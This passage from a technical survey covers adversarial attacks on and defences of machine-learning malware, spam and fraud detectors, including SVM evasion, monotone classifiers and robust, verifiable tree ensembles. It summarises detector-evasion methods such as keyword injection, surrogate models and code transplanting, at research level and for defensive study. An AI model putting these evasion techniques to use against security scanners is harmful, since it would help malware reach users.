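The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, randomly split five times into training and test halves. The threshold allowed 0.5% false positives, or about one benign file per test set, so the operating point was rough.

With full knowledge of the model, 5 to 10 added keywords were enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time, however strongly its training penalised large weights. The RBF SVM took somewhat more keywords to evade. The neural network, which had one hidden layer, seemed much more robust, but mostly because the gradient was too small for the attack to move away from its starting point. The network passes its final sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a score g between 0 and 1, which multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.001 at a score of 0.999, so the attacker has almost no gradient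 to follow when starting from a file with a score near 1.

The density term gave the attack that direction. With it, the attack evaded the neural network far more often and also did better against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. The term hindered the attack on the linear SVM, which already worked without it. The network had seemed robust because its gradients were hidden, an early case of a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later found in image defences.

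Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the features and the type of model but not its weights or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on, labelled them with the detector's decisions, and trained a surrogate model on them. Attacks prepared on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. The 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, which helped the attacker. A real attacker might also have to guess the features.

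### When gradient descent stalls

Han and Rubinstein studied how the kernel parameter γ affects the attack. A larger γ makes similarity fall faster with distance. For a support vector at a squared distance of 20, the similarity is 0.37 when γ = 0.05 and 0.000045 when γ = 0.5, which makes its contribution to the gradient about 800 times smaller. At the larger γ, the gradient nearly vanishes if every support vector is that far away. The attack can also get stuck in a gap between the classes, having moved away from one without getting closer to the other.

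In one test, the SVM had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 4s, and the attack had 30 steps to change the answer. It always succeeded at γ = 0.01, but at γ = 0.125 it succeeded on only 14.8% of the 3s and 11.8% of the 4s, and accuracy on unaltered images was still 99.5%. On a public spam collection, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on spam from 41.8% to 13.3%, with accuracy just above 91% in both cases. The attack usually failed when few support vectors lay within 2/√γ of one from the opposite class, so an operator can estimate the risk in advance by counting them.

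Han and Rubinstein concluded that a well-chosen γ makes the model more robust without reducing accuracy, but their second attack undermines this. On the full ten-digit task with γ = 0.5, plain gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time. When they instead followed the gradient of the current class's score divided by the runner-up's, the attack succeeded every time. The average total change was about 18, slightly less than the 20 or so that the same attack needed against a linear SVM. So the kernel model was no harder to fool than the linear one, and the first attack had failed so often because it searched in the wrong direction. The ratio is useless against a malware detector, because with two classes the scores are negatives of each other and the ratio is always −1, but the density term helps in that case.

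The ratio attack also transferred between models. Han and Rubinstein trained five RBF SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 images, and attacks prepared on one fooled another 65% to 72% of the time. Attacks transferred between linear SVMs 54% to 71% of the time. Attacks prepared on the RBF SVMs fooled a small 600-unit neural network 61% to 69% of the time. Using a different type of shallow model than the attacker expects therefore gives only partial protection.

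### Altered features and altered files

Biggio and colleagues used a feature-space attack, altering lists of keyword counts rather than the PDFs themselves. Altered keyword counts are fairly easy to reproduce in a real PDF, because an attacker can add objects that produce them. Finding a file that matches the altered values is much harder for other features, such as the frequencies of short byte sequences. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) call converting altered features back into a working program the critical challenge for feature-space attacks.

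A problem-space attack works on real files throughout. Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans (2016) used a genetic search, which generates many variants of a malicious PDF, checks that they are still malicious, keeps those the detector gives the lowest scores and varies them again. It needs only the detector's output, not a gradient. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) reports that the search defeated both of its targets, the PDF detectors PDFrate and Hidost. A later attack by Pierazzi and colleagues moved code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that this attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app in all four set-ups tested.

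A feature-space attack may succeed with a set of features that no working file could have. For instance, adding an object to lower a file's score may bring in other objects that raise it again. A feature-space attack may also fail where a real attacker would succeed. The 2013 attack could add at most 50 keywords and remove none, while the search by Xu, Qi and Evans also deleted content. A rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged can alter hundreds of features at once, far more than any small perturbation budget allows.

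Herzog and colleagues describe feature-space attacks as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do. This bound holds only if the simulated attacker has at least as much freedom as the real one. An attacker who can restructure the file may still evade a detector that withstands a feature-space attack with a small budget.

### Scores that can only rise

If attackers mostly add content, the operator can use a model whose score never falls when content is added. Such a model is monotone, meaning that its score f satisfies f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ in every feature. Suppose the scanner flags a file with features x because f(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Adding content produces features x′ ≥ x, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t and the scanner flags the altered file too. This holds for any amount of added content, even if the attacker knows every weight.

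A linear model is monotone if it has no negative weights. In boosted trees, XGBoost enforces the property during training by bounding the values on each side of a split, so that the branch for higher feature values never leads to a lower score. Neither change adds any work at prediction time. (Neural networks need constraints on their layers, which the section on particle-collision triggers describes.)

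A linear PDF detector might add 2.0 for a script and subtract 0.3 for each page. A malicious one-page file with a script then scores 1.7, and six extra pages bring it below zero. A monotone version has to ignore the page count, so the file scores 2.0 however many pages are added. But a genuine 20-page form with a script, which scored −4.0 under the original detector, now also scores 2.0, so the operator must flag both files or neither.

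Incer and colleagues measured this loss in detection on more than a million Windows programs. They dropped features that an attacker could easily switch both on and off, such as the names and addresses a program uses. They kept features that were easy to change in only one direction, such as imported library functions, which an attacker can easily add but not so easily remove. This left all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories. Their monotone XGBoost model detected 62% of later malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier with all the features.

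The loss in performance from monotonicity varies with the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) trained monotone boosted trees on a small PDF collection and reached an average accuracy of 99% with under 2% false positives. But a small PDF collection is probably an easier test than a million programs, including malware that appeared after training.

Monotone models also suit scanners that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied them to execution logs, so that each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. The scanner can then stop a program as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, because later activity could not change the verdict.

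The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise a malicious feature, or malware that the model already misses. It also depends on the operator's judgement of which changes are hard for an attacker to make. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as evidence that a file is harmless, because attackers would struggle to get malware signed by a trusted authority. But Microsoft reports that several malware families carried trusted signatures, often because attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. Microsoft's monotone models don't use signatures or other signs of harmlessness.

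The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoning or attacks that cause false alarms. Kozák and Jureček altered harmless programs so that detectors would classify them as malicious, and found this as effective as disguising malware. Such attacks could get a legitimate company's software blocked. A monotone model may even make them easier, because nothing else in the file can offset a suspicious addition.

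Microsoft deployed its first monotone models in late 2018, alongside its ordinary ones. The monotone models detect less malware overall, but one of them blocks malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month that the other models miss. Another model combines all the scores into a decision. The proof applies to that decision only if a low score from an ordinary classifier cannot cancel a high one from a monotone classifier.

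### Features that malware cannot do without

Another defence is to choose features that an attacker cannot remove without giving up the malicious behaviour. Tong and colleagues (2019) call these conserved features. For example, a PDF that attacks through a script must contain a script, whatever else the attacker changes.

Some features are conserved only after the operator merges alternatives into a single feature. A Windows program can name the library functions it needs in its file or load them while it runs, and switching between the two is easy. Incer and colleagues therefore used one feature for both, so switching does not change the feature's value.

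*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compared EMBER, a large standard set of features for Windows programs, with hand-picked features that are hard to manipulate. With EMBER features, every malicious file in the test evaded a nearest-neighbour classifier. With the hand-picked features, the same type of classifier resisted 93.5% of the attacks and a random forest resisted 98.5%, so the features mattered far more than the model. The random forest scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen benign one 94.6% of the time. A larger feature set helps detection but also gives attackers more fragile features to exploit.

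Conserved features are not enough alone, because innocent additions can still outweigh them in a model. They complement monotone models, which block evasion by addition but not by removal. Herzog and colleagues summarise the 2025 study as proving that every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier on some set of derived features. Finding those features is hard, and a new attack technique may avoid behaviour that every earlier attack needed.

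### Boosted trees in 2025 and 2026

Gradient-boosted trees are still the usual baseline for static detection. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) calls LightGBM on engineered features the reference detector. In *EMBER2024* (2025), a LightGBM model trained on a year of files in six formats detected 94.48% of malware from the following twelve weeks at a 1% false-positive rate, but none of that malware had been altered to evade the model.

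*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors on measures that included speed and robustness to attack. Boosted trees on EMBER features ranked first overall. Their speed score corresponds to about 0.14 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, including feature extraction. The attacks altered real programs without changing what they do, using at most 500 queries per file. The robustness score, from 0 to 1, is the detection rate averaged over increasing numbers of altered bytes. The trees scored 0.80. One neural network that reads raw bytes scored 0.79, perhaps because it reads only the first 100 KB and much of the added content lay beyond that. The other four ordinary networks scored 0.18 or less.

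These attacks were black-box, and a stronger attacker can do much more damage. Herzog and colleagues tested Android detectors against an attacker who knows the model and adds up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. To make so many tests practical, they used each piece's recorded effect on the features instead of rebuilding every app. LightGBM missed all the altered malware it had previously detected. Even an attacker who chose the pieces at random, with no knowledge of the features, succeeded 62.3% of the time on average against the non-monotone detectors.

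In another test, the altered apps also entered the pool from which analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining. The table gives results over 30 months. F1, given in percent, is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malware detected.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Detected malware that then evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Monotone linear model | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0% |
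| Random forest | 38.3 | 7.5 | 79.6% |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

Retraining helped LightGBM only a little. The monotone trees' F1 was more than a third lower than LightGBM's without an attack, but they did much better than LightGBM under attack. The choice between them therefore depends on how much of the malware is likely to be disguised.

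Monotonicity hurt performance largely because the feature list was limited. If a benign app contains every feature that a malicious one has, a monotone model must score it at least as high. This problem affected 32% of the malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when the detector could use every feature string in the app, including strings that first appeared after training.

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, uses a general text encoder to turn each string into a list of numbers. A small network processes each list separately, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position across all the strings. A final linear layer without negative weights turns these maxima into a score. Adding strings can never lower the maxima, so it can never lower the score. MalSets matches LightGBM's F1 without an attack, and its F1 does not drop under one. The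 constraint on the final layer does reduce F1, since the same design without it reached 48.1. The text encoder is a large model, so a scanner with a tight deadline would probably need to store the encodings of common strings in advance.

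## Decision-tree ensembles: exact attacks, robust training and certificates

Monotone constraints protect a malware scanner because malware authors mostly add content. In many other kinds of data, an attacker can move a feature in either direction, so a tree ensemble needs a different defence. Researchers have studied this problem mainly on public datasets, usually scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 and letting the attacker change each one slightly. These tests reveal little about any particular live system, but they measure robustness much more exactly than most tests on spam or malware do.

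### A score made of steps

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and every point in a box gets the same value. The sum of many trees therefore changes only in steps, so gradient attacks such as PGD make no progress on it. If a fraud model has thresholds for the payment amount at 400 and 500 and none in between, raising a payment from 410 to 490 does not change the score, but raising it from 499.99 to 500 may change it a lot.

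The steps also make the problem finite. The value of a feature with nine thresholds can fall into only ten intervals, and its exact position within an interval doesn't affect the ensemble's output. For each combination of intervals, the attacker needs to consider only the point closest to the original input. But 20 such features have 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

### The exact attack

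Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search for the smallest change that evades the classifier into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Standard solvers can discard large groups of combinations at once and still prove that their answer is the smallest possible change.

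The program has a variable p for each split condition, equal to 1 if the altered input meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and a variable ℓ for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. In a small tree adapted from the paper, the root tests whether x₁ < 2. If so, the next node tests whether x₁ < 1, and its leaves hold 2 (yes) and −1 (no). If not, the next node tests whether x₂ < 1, and its leaves hold 1 (yes) and −2 (no). The input (0, 3) scores 2, so the model flags it, and the attacker wants a score of zero or less.

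With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the conditions x₁ < 1, x₁ < 2 and x₂ < 1, and the leaves numbered in the order above, the constraints are:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | A value below 1 is also below 2 |
| ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = p₂ = 1 − (ℓ₃ + ℓ₄) | The leaf is on the side that the root selects |
| ℓ₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − ℓ₂ | The leaf agrees with the test x₁ < 1 |
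| ℓ₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − ℓ₄ | The leaf agrees with the test x₂ < 1 |
| 2ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ − 2ℓ₄ ≤ 0 | The model no longer flags the input |

The objective is the squared Euclidean distance from (0, 3), which for this tree equals 4 − p₁ − 3p₂ + 4p₃. For the original input, p₁ and p₂ are 1 and p₃ is 0, so the distance is zero. Raising x₁ to 1 changes p₁ to 0, increases the squared distance to 1 and leads to the leaf with value −1. The only other leaf with a negative value requires x₁ to be at least 2, which makes the squared distance at least 4. The solver therefore returns (1, 3).

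For an ensemble, the program includes leaf variables and constraints for every tree, and the last constraint sums the leaf values across all trees. Trees that test the same condition share a single p, which prevents the solver from raising x₁ in one tree while lowering it in another. A different norm changes only the weights in the objective, except that the max norm needs one extra variable for the largest change.

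Further constraints can describe how features depend on each other. For example, if a payment's currency is recorded as a set of yes/no features, a single equation ensures that the altered payment still has exactly one currency. Such constraints exclude some of the impossible inputs that make feature-space attacks unrealistic.

### Why the problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time for every ensemble unless P = NP. Even deciding whether any input has a positive score, regardless of distance, is NP-complete.

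Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The clause is false on only one path through the tree, here x₁ false, x₂ true and x₃ false. With 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path holds −13, and every other leaf holds 1. Values that satisfy all the clauses therefore score 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. A fast way to find inputs with positive scores would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

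The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinarily trained ensembles may be easier. The solver found exact answers for an ordinary boosted model with 1,000 trees.

### Accurate but brittle

The main experiment used images of handwritten 2s and 6s, with 784 pixels each. The boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images and a random forest 0.20%, compared with 1.5% for logistic regression. Kantchelian and colleagues then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model. They measured the change in four ways: the number of altered pixels, the total change, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by all four measures.

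An SVM with the RBF kernel seemed the hardest to fool, but that result is less certain because the attacks on the SVM and on a small neural network used gradients or changed one pixel at a time, and may have missed smaller changes that would also work. Han and Rubinstein later showed that a gradient attack on such an SVM can easily stall. The attacks on the trees and on logistic regression were both exact, and the trees were also easier to fool than logistic regression.

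The brittleness comes partly from where ordinary training puts the thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, examined boosted trees trained on the same two digits. More than 80% of the pixels in this collection are fully black (0) or fully white (1), and many of the thresholds lay very close to those values. A threshold at 0.01 separates black pixels from slightly grey ones, but a change of 0.01 to a black pixel crosses it.

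Kantchelian and colleagues tried to fix the problem by retraining. Before building each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current model, and added the results to the training data. The exact attack was too slow for this, so they used a faster one that repeatedly changes the single most damaging pixel. It finds that pixel by following all the paths that one change could open up, visiting each node of a tree at most once. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images.

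The retrained model was slightly more accurate than the original, and an attacker had to alter many more pixels to fool it. But under the other three measures, smaller changes than before were enough. Retraining had protected the model against large changes to a few pixels but made it more sensitive to small changes in many. The gain is less certain than the loss, because the true distances for the retrained model may be smaller than those reported. The solver had not finished with that model after a day, so the reported distances are the smallest it found in an hour.

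### One-split trees, feature by feature

The exact attack becomes easy for one type of ensemble. A decision stump is a tree with a single split, so each stump depends on only one feature. If the attacker has a separate limit for each feature, as under the max norm, then the worst value of one feature doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Andriushchenko and Hein used this to split the problem into one small search per feature. For a malicious input x,

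min over δ of F(x + δ) = Σₖ [ min over |δₖ| ≤ ε of Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ) ],

where Fₖ is the sum of all the stumps that test feature k.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and a malicious input has x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.30. The model starts with a score of 0.3. It adds 1.2 if x₁ ≥ 0.45, subtracts 0.5 if x₁ ≥ 0.55, and adds 0.8 if x₂ ≥ 0.25. The input therefore scores 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.3.

The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. The two stumps that test x₁ contribute 0 below 0.45, 1.2 between 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.7 from 0.55 upwards, so their lowest contribution is 0. The attacker can also move x₂ below 0.25, which removes the 0.8. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.3, and the model still flags the input. This result is a certificate, and it required checking only five intervals, three for x₁ and two for x₂.

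The algorithm sorts the thresholds of each feature and keeps a running total as it passes them. With T stumps, the time grows as T log T. The method works just as well if each feature has its own ε, but it fails if the attacker has a single limit on the total change. The attacker must then choose which features to change, a knapsack problem like the one spammers face when some words count more toward the limit than others.

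### A bound for deeper trees

A deeper tree tests several features along one path, so the problem no longer separates by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein separate it by tree instead. They find the lowest-valued leaf the attacker could reach in each tree and add up these values. The true worst case can't be lower than this sum, so a positive sum proves the input is safe. The check visits each leaf at most once.

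A negative sum is inconclusive, because the worst cases of different trees may require incompatible changes to the input. In the stump example, the first stump's worst case of 0 requires lowering x₁, while the second's worst case of −0.5 requires raising it. Adding the worst cases of all three stumps gives 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.2, so the bound fails to certify an input that is safe.

The gap between the bound and the exact result depends on how the trees were trained. For ordinary boosted trees on the 2s and 6s, with ε = 0.3, the bound certified none of the test images, although the exact method showed that 10.4% of them were correctly classified and safe. After robust training, the two results differed by at most half a percentage point on all eight two-class datasets. Robust training probably helps because it keeps thresholds away from the data, so fewer thresholds are within the attacker's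 reach and fewer conflicts arise.

### Splits that leave a margin

Ordinary training chooses each split to separate the classes as well as possible, regardless of how close the points are to the threshold. An attacker could move any point within ε of the threshold to the other side, so robust splitting scores each split as if the attacker had put each such training point on whichever side does the most harm.

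Suppose that one feature has the values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 for three benign points and 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90 for three malicious ones, and that an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.1. Ordinary training would put the threshold at 0.50, which classifies all six points correctly when there is no attack. But an attacker can move the points at 0.45 and 0.55 across it, so only four are correct under attack. A threshold at 0.675 misclassifies the malicious point at 0.55, but no point is within 0.1 of the threshold, so it classifies five points correctly with or without an attack.

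Training algorithms usually measure a split by its information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. The split at 0.50 gains 1 bit on the original points, but only 0.08 bits after the two middle points swap sides. The split at 0.675 gains 0.46 bits both before and after the swap, so robust training chooses it. A split at 0.325 would do equally well, but its one error is a false alarm.

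If only malicious points can move, a threshold at 0.50 becomes better than one at 0.675, because it classifies all six original points correctly and five of six under attack. Users of legitimate software or bank accounts rarely try to appear malicious, so a defence that assumes both classes move may give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues brought robust splitting to XGBoost. When many points lie near a threshold, finding the worst way to distribute them between the two branches is hard, and training would have to do this for every possible split. Their shortcut for boosted trees checks only four cases: all the points near the threshold stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all change sides. The split's score is the worst of the four. In the example, the worst case is swapping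 the two middle points.

Two other methods use the same idea. Treant chooses splits by repeatedly minimising the loss under attack, which is slow. GROOT, by Vos and Verwer (2021), finds the best split under attack and needs only constant time per candidate threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein also account for how much damage the attacker could do to the trees already in the ensemble. Training time for their trees grows quadratically with the number of examples, while XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than linearly.

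Chen and colleagues also suggest why the 2015 retraining had mixed results. Boosting never revises a tree once it is in the ensemble, so the early trees were not trained on later attacks and remained weak points. Robust splitting protects every tree, including the first.

### Splits with different costs

A single ε for all features rarely matches what an attacker can do. Chen and colleagues point out that each feature can have its own limit. An attacker can then push a sample across a split if its feature value is within that feature's limit of the threshold.

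For instance, suppose each of the six points in the example has the same value on two features, the amount of a payment and the age of the account, both scaled from 0 to 1. A fraudster can change the amount by 0.1 but can't change the age of a stolen account. Under attack, the best split on the amount classifies five points correctly, while a split on age at 0.50 classifies all six correctly. Training with a separate limit for each feature therefore splits on age, whereas with a single ε of 0.1 the two features would score the same.

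In 2021, Yizheng Chen and colleagues developed cost-aware tree ensembles of this kind for security applications, where the cost of a change can also depend on its direction. For example, a fraudster who lowers the amount of a payment gives up money. As with monotone models, the protection depends on how accurately the operator estimates the cost of each change.

### Accuracy before and after hardening

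Andriushchenko and Hein compared ordinary boosted trees with both kinds of robust training. All the trees had depth 4, and the attacker could change every feature by up to ε. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original test inputs, then under the worst possible attack.

| Dataset | ε (max norm) | Ordinary | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
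| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
| Speed signs, 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 85.8 / 68.6 | 88.5 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 79.1 |

The gains are largest on the shoes and digits and smallest on the speed signs. Most pixels in the digit images are 0 or 1, so the attacker can't push them across a threshold in the middle, and the robust model placed nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Tables of measurements rarely have such gaps between values. On the diabetes and RNA data, robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by up to seven percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 13 to 20 points.

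Retraining on altered inputs did better here than in 2015, raising accuracy under attack on the 2s and 6s from 10.4% to 84.9%. This time, the altered training images followed the same norm as the test, which suggests that mismatched norms partly caused the earlier failure. But retraining was still worse than robust splitting on most of the datasets. On a pair of traffic signs, hardening even reduced accuracy under attack, from 94.0% for ordinary trees to 91.6% with retraining and 90.3% with the method of Chen and colleagues.

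In their own tests, Chen and colleagues used a different measure, the average change needed to fool the model. For an ensemble of 1,000 trees on the 2s and 6s, the exact attack showed that robust splitting raised this average from 0.064 to 0.315. A faster attack that only queries the model gave 0.168 without robust splitting and 0.406 with it, so it made the ordinary model look 2.6 times as robust as it was. Tests of network intrusion detectors can overestimate robustness in the same way.

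Trees trained with robust splitting make predictions the same way as ordinary trees, but they may need to be deeper. In this test, the robust model's trees had depth 6 instead of 4, so 1,000 trees would need up to 6,000 comparisons per input instead of 4,000.

### Ensembles that are easy to check

A certificate is most useful when the operator can compute it for thousands of inputs after every retraining. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), restricts the ensemble's structure so that exact checking is always fast.

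The conflict in the stump example arose because two trees had nearby thresholds on the same feature, at 0.45 and 0.55. Calzavara and colleagues require thresholds on the same feature to be more than 2ε apart if they belong to different trees, and call the result a large-spread ensemble. An attacker can move a feature only within a range of width 2ε, which is too narrow to contain thresholds from two trees. The attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict.

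This makes the check simple for a forest of 101 trees that decides by majority vote. For each tree, the algorithm finds the smallest change that would make it vote wrongly. It then combines the 51 smallest changes. If the combined change exceeds the budget, no attack exists. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, whichever norm is used to measure the budget.

Building such a forest is harder. Calzavara and colleagues first tried to select compatible trees from an ordinary forest, but every pair of trees they examined had thresholds too close together. Their training algorithm therefore also pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

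The next table compares ordinary and large-spread forests with 101 trees of depth 6, at the largest budget tested for each dataset. Each pair of figures gives accuracy in percent without and with an attack. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows what share of inputs must be attacked before the large-spread forest makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one.

| Dataset | ε (max norm) | Ordinary | Large-spread | Break-even share |
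|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99 / about 67 | 99 / 94 | any |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96 / about 51 | 92 / 89 | about 10% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98 / 78 | 88 / 88 | 50% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94 / 81 | 85 / 82 | 90% |

The large-spread forest looks excellent on the images but much less attractive on the two security datasets. On Webspam, nine out of ten inputs would have to be under attack to justify the loss of accuracy. That share is calculated for the best possible attacks, and it would be even higher with weaker attackers. With smaller attack budgets, thresholds can be closer together and the forest loses less accuracy. At ε = 0.0002, it lost three points of accuracy on clean Webspam inputs and gained two on attacked ones.

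Checking the large-spread forest was much faster. On the 2s and 6s, the new tool checked it on every test image in 129 seconds altogether. An existing tool took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, and left 168 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes per image only reduced that to 166.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of counting votes. Under the max norm, the check finds the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the values. This is the same sum as Andriushchenko and Hein's bound, but it is exact here because attacks on different trees can't conflict. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes. A modified version of LightGBM trains these models by excluding any threshold too close to one in an earlier tree, which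 can eventually leave it with no splits to choose from.

Under the other norms, the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted trees. The proof uses stumps on separate features, where crossing each threshold uses about as much of the attacker's budget as it adds to the score. If the stumps add 3, 5 and 7, an attacker with a budget of 8 who needs to add 8 to the score can cross the first two thresholds. If the budget and the target are both 9, no attack works, because no combination of the three numbers adds up to 9. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

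The checker can fill in a table of the most damage possible for each number of trees and each amount of budget, as in standard solutions to the knapsack problem. This is fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as the number of features changed. For other norms, the checker can round down the amount of budget used on each tree and round up the total budget. It may then report an attack that doesn't exist, but it never misses a real one. According to Calzavara and colleagues, checking large-spread boosted trees was up to a hundred times faster than checking ordinary ones with existing methods.

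### Where the time goes

Robust training and verification happen before the model is deployed, so they don't count towards its real-time deadline, but they limit how often an operator can retrain it. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) timed each step of the process on six datasets.

The first step is to choose ε, which most earlier work did by hand. Gerlach and colleagues trained an ordinary random forest and searched for the ε at which an attacker could overturn about 10% of its correct decisions. This ε ranged from 0.06 for German credit records to 0.00015 for a payment dataset, so a value copied from one dataset could be badly wrong for another. Each step of the search requires solving the exact attack, which takes steeply longer as the depth and number of trees increase. The number of trees had little effect on ε, however, so the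 search could use a smaller forest. With a tenth of the trees, it was between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, although the trees still had to be about as deep as in the final model.

On the payments data, an ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 77% without an attack to 10% under one. This drop is far larger than the attack budget ε was supposed to allow, perhaps because ε was chosen using a forest with different settings. A GROOT forest reached 77% without an attack and 76% under one, while Andriushchenko and Hein's method, restricted to stumps, reached 78% in both cases. Training on at most 10,000 examples took 0.3 seconds for the ordinary forest, 2.5 seconds for GROOT and 47 minutes for the stumps.

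Figures like 78% in both cases need some care, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Gerlach and colleagues suspected that some ordinary boosted models in their tests had gained robustness by predicting the larger class most of the time. Accuracy alone can't rule this out, so a security team would also want to know how much fraud the model catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

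GROOT forests and forests trained with the robust splits of Chen and colleagues took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while the stumps took about a tenth of their training time. Boosted trees were generally about ten times faster to verify than random forests, perhaps partly because the search for good settings had given the models different sizes. Verification time matters most during that search, since each candidate has to go through the exact attack before the next one. Verifying fewer inputs, or using a bound instead of the exact attack, would shorten the search.

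### Sensitivity across the whole input space

These certificates apply to one input at a time, so a model can pass on every test input and still behave erratically elsewhere. Newer work examines whether a chosen feature can change the decision anywhere in the input space. A 2025 study at the machine-learning conference ICLR proved that even finding one such case is NP-hard, and presented a tool that could find one in fairly large ensembles, though a single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

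Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the sensitive regions of the input space instead. An ensemble's thresholds divide this space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. A region is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, across at most a set number of thresholds, can move the score by more than a set amount. One of their examples has two trees and two features with two thresholds each, which makes nine regions. Crossing one threshold of the first feature can change the score from −15 to 70, a change of 85. If the set amount is 80, these two regions are sensitive and the other seven are not.

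XCount splits the problem into pairs of settings for the chosen features and estimates the combined count by random sampling. The estimate is within 10% of the true number with at least 90% probability. In tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best method. It solved fewer than half of the problems whose ensembles had more than 400 distinct thresholds, so many models in real use are probably still too large for it.

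The count gives every region equal weight, including tiny ones and ones where no real input would fall, so it is more useful for comparing similar models than for measuring risk. Naik and colleagues used it to compare boosted trees that predict income from census data. They trained the trees with increasingly strong L1 regularisation, which discourages unnecessary splits. The number of sensitive regions tended to fall as the penalty rose, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

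## Network intrusion detectors

Tree ensembles are also common in network intrusion detection, where software watches traffic for attacks such as floods, port scans and password guessing. The detector may alert an analyst or block the traffic automatically. Early systems searched the contents of each packet for known patterns, which takes a lot of computation and fails on encrypted traffic. Many newer systems therefore classify statistical summaries of whole exchanges between machines.

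### From packets to flow features

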